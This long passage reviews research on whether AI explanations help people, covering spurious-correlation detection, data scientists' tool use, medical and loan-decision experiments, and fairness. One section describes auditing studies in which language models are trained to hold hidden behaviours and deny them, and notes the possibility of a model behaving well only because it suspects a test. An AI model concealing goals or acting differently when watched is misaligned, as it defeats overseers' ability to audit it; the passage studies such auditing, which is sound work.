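Success stories don't show how explanations perform when a fault is present but unknown. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults themselves. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they altered the training images of one category by adding a hospital tag or stripes, or by blurring the background.

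To check that a model relied on the mark, the researchers selected pictures without it that the model had placed in other categories, added the mark, and measured the share that moved to the marked category. If 90 out of 100 moved, the score was 0.90. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and category.

The team then compared heat maps on an index of visual similarity, where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For hand X-rays that contained the tag, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A tester who already suspected the tag could therefore confirm it fairly well. But maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so the tester might also blame a model with no fault. None of the heat-map methods reliably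 revealed the blurred background.

A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. On such pictures, the faulty and normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of the fault. The results don't clearly support this, because the team counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from three of the methods did differ. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare with, and a map of a picture without a tag can't point to the tag.

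The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were told in advance about possible spurious signals and others were not. The study compared heat maps, a ranking of the most influential training pictures, and TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. These were the median ratings:

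| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, but explanations helped a little more than the paper's title suggests. People with heat maps or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while people with predictions alone rated the two the same. A developer who becomes doubtful might investigate further. Only people with both TCAV and a warning rated the faulty model below the midpoint, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand.

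*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues more optimistically in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. This paper and the aeroplane case are reasons not to treat the negative result as universal. Still, confirming a suspected fault is clearly much easier than discovering an unknown one.

### How data scientists use the tools

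An explanation that contains signs of a fault is useful only if people notice them. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six had graphs of an interpretable model like the pneumonia one, and the other five had SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

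The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model's predicted incomes then jumped at 38. They asked directly about each problem area, such as the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

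Participants still identified only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. They could probably have worked out both without an explanation. Participants found an average of just one of the four faults in the data itself. Four people noticed the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under several names.

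They were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The study had no group without the tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered overall. It does show that people can see evidence of a fault and accept it as something real about the world.

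Kaur and colleagues then used the same models in a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in any of the charts meant.

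Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings for deployment. Participants read the interpretable model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's charts, which supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read.

### Planted behaviours in language models

Auditors of large language models often look for a tendency, such as flattering users or pursuing a concealed goal, rather than a spurious correlation. Some of their tools translate the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) into words. To test such tools, researchers train a model to have a secret behaviour and check whether an auditor can find it.

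The auditor is now often an AI agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model's behaviour. The same two steps exposed the horse tag. But the agent's single success doesn't show that it needed the tools.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it when asked. An agent then investigated the models with 13 combinations of tools.

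The most effective tools used another language model to write a wide variety of prompts, so that the agent could see how the target responded, and did not look inside the target. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. Tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent might not use the tool enough, might miss the useful evidence, or might not turn it into the right hypothesis. The data scientists who saw the jump at 38 had much the same difficulty.

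The agent's success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A tool's success on planted behaviours may therefore poorly predict its success on faults that arise on their own.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on natural behaviours. They built software that finds odd responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to investigate the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma model gave the output range of a piece of code, `randomNum(10, 2)`, as whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",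 the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the old names had evidently caused most of the mistakes.

The team used experiments like this to build a set of edits with known effects. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read a conversation and estimate the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour substantially. Half of the edits had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest by no more than 15. In some conditions, Opus could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. One answered questions about the activations, one described them in prose, and one listed the active concepts.

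None of the tools helped Opus tell effective edits from ineffective ones. The team measured AUC, here the probability that Opus rated a random effective edit above a random ineffective one. On 1,294 edits, the tools changed AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every 95% interval included zero. Other companies' models used in place of Opus did no better with the tools.

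The reason seems to be that the tools describe what a model is representing but not how that causes its behaviour. Their output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, the prose descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave traces that don't belong in the conversation. For example, if a model has learned to conceal a secret word, the word may show up in its activations when nobody has mentioned it. The cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt, so nothing stood out.

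Defenders of these tools say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for auditors to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had explained a model's strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This suggests that auditors could have found these hypotheses without looking inside the model. However, the study covered only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

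The team also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confidently worded but often wrong about those effects.

When an auditor can edit the prompt, testing an edit is better than predicting its effect, and a complete investigation cost only about one or two dollars. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test and did not say so. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic has used the tools for such questions in its published assessments of new models, generally with caveats about how far to trust the results. The negative result from Karvonen and colleagues is a reason for more caution, because tools that can't identify known causes are less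 credible when the cause is unknown. That result doesn't rule out that the tools do better on those harder questions, or that they would have helped Opus if it had been able to alter the activations as well as read them.

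## Whether people decide better with an explanation than with the AI's answer alone

A loan officer who receives an AI's recommendation can only accept or override it, unlike an auditor. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on people in this position. On average, people who saw an explanation decided slightly more accurately than people who saw only the AI's answer, but the difference is so small that it may be zero.

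### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants in these studies had to classify cases, and Haag compared the shares they got right. To combine tasks of different difficulty, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) ÷ spread of individual scores

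If individual scores on a task have a spread (standard deviation) of 15 percentage points, Haag's estimates translate into accuracy as follows.

| Answer and explanation compared with | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 7.8 |
| Answer alone, all studies | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 1.4 |
| Answer alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.8 |
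| Answer alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 4.2 |

For the loan officer, an added effect of 1.4 points would mean one or two more correct decisions per hundred applications. The first two estimates come from partly different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough figure. Still, the AI's answer clearly accounts for most of the benefit of a system that also gives explanations.

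An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, compared with about 60 per group for an effect of 0.52. Most experiments on explanations have far fewer than 1,900 people per group, so a non-significant result in any one of them is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect.

The added effect may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The estimated effect of explanations was larger in the groups with a higher risk, and the differences between the three groups were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

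This pattern rests on only four studies, and it did not appear in the comparison with no AI. In that comparison, studies at low risk of bias found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the difference could be due to chance. These results are not enough to conclude that bad methods produced the whole added effect of explanations, but the better studies don't establish that the effect exists.

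The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag's estimates of the added effect were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The last two have wide intervals (−0.14 to 0.27 and −0.26 to 0.21), so the analysis could have missed a modest difference between types. Haag did not examine written rationales from language models as a separate type.

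The small average hides some large benefits and some large harms, perhaps partly because users could check the answers more easily in some experiments than in others. But most of the variation came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the estimate barely changed (0.10) and the remaining studies agreed fairly well.

Two earlier analyses are consistent with these results. According to Haag, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered only nine articles, found a similarly small added effect that was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Mishra and colleagues, compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average. AI advice can therefore improve people's decisions while leaving them less accurate than the AI's, and an explanation usually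 adds too little to make up the difference.

### Why following more advice adds so little

In the earlier worked example, the invented users followed more of the AI's right answers when they saw explanations, but also more of its wrong ones, so the gains and losses partly cancelled out. Several real experiments have found the same pattern.

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021). According to Mishra and colleagues, explanations in these experiments made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Participants in the 2016 LIME experiments had used explanations to reject bad models, but those models had one large fault that showed up in case after case. Someone judging a single answer from a generally good model has much less evidence to use.

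Language models can write fluent explanations in any tone, so researchers can test whether persuasiveness matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people each judged 20 cases, either whether a secondary-school student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the answers and was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a one-paragraph explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

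Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase with persuasive explanations was of borderline significance, and it tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The extreme explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

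The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. In the groups with explanations, people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. This analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But it would explain how people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming noticeably more accurate.

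Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found much the same in a task closer to real work. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for example, instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 gave the right answer in 16 of every 20 cases. Participants saw its answer alone, with written reasons, with highlighted words, or with both.

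Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Written reasons made the tutors reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones. When GPT-4 was wrong, the tutors were wrong too in 66% of cases if they saw only its answer and in 75% if they also saw its reasons. Explanations also slowed the tutors, who spent an average of 5.9 seconds on each case with the answer alone and 10.3 seconds with written reasons.

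Other information about how an AI works can persuade people in the same way. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI made three separate judgements of each asking price, based on the photographs, the specifications and both together. Participants who saw all three judgements followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the combined one (74.7% against 69.8%), but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%).

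The extra verdicts changed people's behaviour only when the verdict based on the photographs matched the one based on the specifications. Participants apparently took this agreement as a sign that the advice was right. That was a reasonable guess, but the team had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, and participants had no way to know this.

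### A large gain among radiologists

Some experiments have found much larger benefits. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published patient cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw one kind of advice from GPT-4: a plain answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain-of-thought explanation that led step by step to one diagnosis.

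| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain-of-thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). This difference is about five times the average added effect in the example above, and the radiologists were experienced and worked on real cases.

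However, the two groups received different advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation. Here it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%, so a radiologist who accepted every answer without reading the reasoning would have scored 5 points higher in the chain-of-thought group. Better advice could account for a large part of the 7.2 points.

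The team tested this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, chain-of-thought still had a significant advantage over the plain answer (p = .016). The second test used only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these, radiologists got 94.0% right with chain-of-thought and 89.6% with the plain answer, a difference that was not significant. Those with the list of five diagnoses, who had gained least overall, got 95.8%.

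Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second test leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which the groups received advice of different quality. The test also uses fewer cases, so it could easily miss a real benefit of 3 or 4 points. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage over the plain answer was significant only at the 10% level.

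The team attributes the benefit to step-by-step reasoning, which it says helped the radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with chain-of-thought explanations. With the list of five diagnoses, they accepted a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, which fits the team's explanation. The results for the plain answer don't fit it, because radiologists accepted 25.0% or 30.6% of wrong diagnoses, depending on whether the few words that came with the answer were correct.

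Those two groups differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses with chain-of-thought and 81.2% with the plain answer. When the explanation was also right, the figures were 90.8% and 90.1%. If anything, the longer explanations seem to have made right answers more convincing, even when GPT-4 gave bad reasons for them.

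A fifth group of radiologists, shown the chain-of-thought diagnoses without the reasoning, could have settled much of this. They would have had the same advice as the chain-of-thought group, so any difference between the two groups would have been the effect of the explanation. Without that group, the experiment is fairly good evidence that step-by-step advice is better than GPT-4's default output, but much weaker evidence that the radiologists benefited from reading the steps.

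### Brain scans, skin lesions and insulin doses

Other medical researchers have shown the same clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation. Haag excluded such designs because what people have already seen can affect their later answers. But these designs avoid the radiology experiment's problem and need fewer participants, which matters when the participants are busy doctors.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recruited 35 neurosurgeons, more than half of them still in training. Each read 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs, and then saw a heat map and could revise again. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7%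 after the AI's answer and 88.5% after the heat map. The first increase was significant (p = .002) and the second was not (p = .35).

The AI's accuracy on these scans was 88.0%, and the neurosurgeons ended up with nearly the same accuracy. They changed their minds only when they disagreed with the AI, which brought their answers closer to its answers. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heat-map methods and chosen the one that best matched the model's behaviour, so unfaithful explanations were probably not the main problem. They conclude from the participants' comments that the maps did not give the reasons or clinical features a doctor would need to recognise a wrong answer.

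This study also shows how the choice of comparison can distort a summary of the literature. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They report that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions found a positive effect. One of their examples is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the neurosurgeons had gained 5.2 of those 6 points before they saw a heat map, as the reviewers acknowledge elsewhere. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias. For both reasons, a count of positive results is a poor guide to what explanations add.

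In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists diagnosed more accurately, on average, when the AI explained its answer. The mean of their sensitivity (the share of melanomas they recognised) and specificity (the share of other lesions they correctly ruled out) was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant (p = .013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

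In contrast, clinicians in a study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Users also relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. We would expect results in both directions if the true effect of adding an explanation is close to zero and varies a little with the task and the explanation.

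An insulin dose, unlike an image classification, can be nearly right. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 patients. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as earlier blood glucose readings. At least a week passed between stages.

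The clinicians' average error fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation. The total improvement was statistically significant, but neither step was significant on its own. Practice may have contributed, because the clinicians saw the same patients three times, with the conditions always in the same order. Only the less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate. Confidence increased in both groups, and the average rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation.

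The team then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. In ten further tests, they kept the AI's recommended dose but scrambled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that a factor might appear with another factor's effect. The explanations then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians were reading the explanations and not just reassured by having them. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, by contrast, highlighting random words was almost as useful as highlighting the ones LIME selected. However, He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so the score could fall if a clinician kept the right dose but became less sure of it after reading nonsense. With eight people and ten cases, the size of the harm is also very uncertain.

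### When the AI is better than its user

In several of these experiments, people would have done better if they had accepted every answer from the AI. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In the praise experiment it was right 80% of the time, and neither the tutors nor the online participants reached 77% in any condition. The people buying used cars overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and the AI was right in more than two-thirds of those cases.

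A calculation shows why overriding the AI can do so much damage. Suppose a user and an AI each answer the same 100 yes/no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | AI 80% accurate, user 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate, user 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they disagree | 32 | 42 |
| AI right, user wrong | 16 | 36 |
| User right, AI wrong | 16 | 6 |

If the user and the AI are equally accurate, a user who always keeps her own answer loses nothing, and she can improve only by identifying which disagreements the AI has got wrong. In the second case, where the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, keeping her own answer corrects 6 of the AI's mistakes but adds 36 of her own. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every AI answer would raise her accuracy from 60% to 90%, and one that also let her identify those 6 mistakes would raise it to 96%.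 Persuasion alone would therefore provide 30 of the 36 percentage points she could gain.

The calculation probably overestimates how well the user would do, because people and AIs often find the same cases difficult. When the participants in the praise experiment worked without AI, they were wrong on more than half of the cases in which GPT-4 would have misled them. Rejecting GPT-4's answer in those cases does not help someone who would have given the same answer without it.

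Experience did not help the tutors use the AI well. Without AI, they were about as accurate as the people recruited online (69.6% and 71.4%). Averaged over all conditions, the tutors got 71.2% right and the online group 74.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the tutors' readiness to override the AI when it was right. The online group, who had less training, followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and scored higher because the AI was usually right.

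A larger medical experiment supports the same point. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Rejecting right advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did.

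The annotations led people to reject correct advice less often and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. A mark on a scan shows a doctor where to look, so it may be easier to check than most heat maps. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that when the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. With that improvement, a doctor who was right 70% of the time without AI would be right about 81% of the time. But the figure compares annotated advice with no AI and leaves out cases where the advice was wrong, so it greatly overstates what the annotations added.

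So if the AI is much better than its user, an explanation can improve decisions without helping anyone recognise a mistake. The bank could get the same improvement more simply by telling its officers to accept every recommendation. It might still prefer not to, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In the second column of the table, a user who always keeps her own answer avoids 6 of the AI's mistakes but makes 36 of her own, which is worthwhile only if one of the AI's mistakes does more than six times as much harm as one of hers.

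The bank also has to know that its AI really is better. Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier did very well on held-out posts, but a user who accepted all its answers for that reason would have been wrong on more than four in ten web pages.

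## Whether explanations expose bias and make decisions fairer

An AI that is right more often than its users can still treat one group of people worse than another. If the bank's model wrongly refuses loans to women more often than to men, an officer who accepts all its recommendations will do the same. Many people expect explanations to prevent this. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) quotes a Forbes article reporting that financial companies use explainable AI to make sure their loan decisions are fair.

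For that to work, the officer has to notice the bias and correct for it, and her corrections have to make the decisions fairer overall. She might notice that the model marks women down but follow it anyway, or override it for the wrong women, accepting some who will default and still refusing others who would repay. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, most earlier research measured only how fair people thought an AI was, and we can't learn much from that about the decisions they make.

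### Biased advice about X-rays

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* testing whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the American drug regulator, the FDA, had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

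The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone.

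One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The team had trained it to estimate age from X-rays and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

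| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, but this could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

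Pneumonia affects the lungs, so a map that highlights bones should arouse suspicion. The accuracy figures don't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlighted bones or saw them and accepted the prediction anyway. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this case the map showed only a coloured region, so the clinician would have had to realise that bone density indicates age and that the model was using age as a proxy for pneumonia.

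The experiment is good evidence that heat maps don't reliably help clinicians correct a systematic error. But it measured accuracy without comparing older patients with younger ones, and a comparison between groups is needed to tell whether explanations make decisions fairer.

### Equal acceptance rates

A common measure of fairness is demographic parity, which requires a system to accept the same share of each group. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, express it as a ratio:

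parity = acceptance rate for women ÷ acceptance rate for men

In their experiment, participants judged loan applicants in batches of five women and five men. The AI recommended accepting two of the women and three of the men, so its parity, the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, was about 0.67. American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A participant who accepted one more woman than the AI recommended and changed nothing else would have raised the ratio to 1.

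Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, and that a model accepts exactly those people. Its parity is again 0.67, though it made no mistakes. To reach a ratio of 1 while still accepting 60 men, the bank would have to lend to 20 women who would default. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes this objection and two alternatives that it led to. Equality of opportunity requires a system to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. Equality of odds also requires it to accept the same share of unqualified people. The model in this example satisfies both.

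A study can therefore find that explanations made decisions fairer by one measure and less fair by another. Choosing between measures is partly a moral decision, since women might repay less often because of past pay discrimination.

### Protected features and proxies

Goyal and colleagues studied whether it matters if a model discriminates directly on a protected trait such as gender or through a proxy. They took real loans from Prosper, a lending website, and assigned each applicant an invented gender so that men in the data repaid more often than women. Some models received the applicant's gender. Others instead received an invented university, sometimes a women's college.

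The 350 participants predicted whether each loan applicant would repay on time. They saw the AI's prediction and a few facts about the applicant, such as occupation and loan size. More than half also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. Nobody mentioned fairness to them until they had judged the first ten applicants.

The explanations helped people notice the model's gender bias but made their decisions less equal. When the model used gender, participants who saw the explanatory charts rated it as significantly less fair than those who saw only its predictions. Many wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, but their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points, while their rate for men did not change significantly.

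When the model used applicants' universities, the charts did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was, and they lowered the acceptance of women by 7 points. Some participants seem to have used the chart to justify the prediction. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

Part of the fall may come from how the team counted answers. Participants could answer "neutral", and the analysis treated this as agreement with the AI. Someone who saw that the model was marking a woman down for her gender and answered "neutral" was therefore counted as refusing her. The team's reading of the written comments suggests that some people did this. Even so, a bank would get the same result if it followed its model's recommendation whenever an officer was undecided.

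Participants also became more accurate with explanations, because the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so refusing more women improved accuracy. Improving accuracy can conflict with improving parity, and these explanations would have looked successful if the experiment had reported only accuracy.

Goyal and colleagues mention a similar result from Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), who studied bids in a rental housing market. Explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they stopped seeing the AI's predictions.

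A list of features cannot show that one of them is a proxy for a trait such as gender, because that depends on how the feature and the trait are related across the population, and software computes the list from the model and one applicant's data. If the chart shows "university: −8", the model lowered the applicant's score because of her university. The chart would look the same if half of that university's students were men, so the reader has to know who studies there to recognise the proxy. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory.

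The reader must also decide whether the feature is a legitimate reason for the decision. Income correlates with gender in many countries, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes explanations that identify unjustified proxies. The method requires someone to specify, using knowledge from outside the model, which applicants in different groups have equal aptitude for the task.

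Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from invented Singaporean résumés and asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess each candidate's gender. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1 with F1, a measure of classification accuracy. The model scored 0.47 when given only the languages a candidate spoke. Adding school activities raised the score to 0.77, then adding volunteering raised it to 0.86, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98. A chart that gave each of these details a small weight would not look alarming, even if together they let the model infer the candidate's gender almost perfectly.

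### Fairer results without better judgment

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether people who suspect an AI of bias override the decisions it got wrong. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and say whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Most American professors are men and most teachers are women, and models trained on data that reflect this tend to mistake female professors for teachers and male teachers for professors. The researchers included some biographies on which the AI made these mistakes. It classified eight of the 14 correctly.

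Researchers trained two models on different vocabularies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". Both models gave the same answers on all 14 biographies, so their results were equally biased. One group of participants saw only the AI's answers, and two groups also saw the words that one of the models had used, highlighted by LIME.

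Participants rated the model with job-related words at 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the one with gendered words at 2.54. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the AI's answers, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two groups with explanations.

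The additional overrides did not make people more accurate. People overrode more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could be due to chance.

Yet by one measure, the gendered highlights made decisions fairer. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of male professors, a gap of 19.3 points (calculated before rounding). Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

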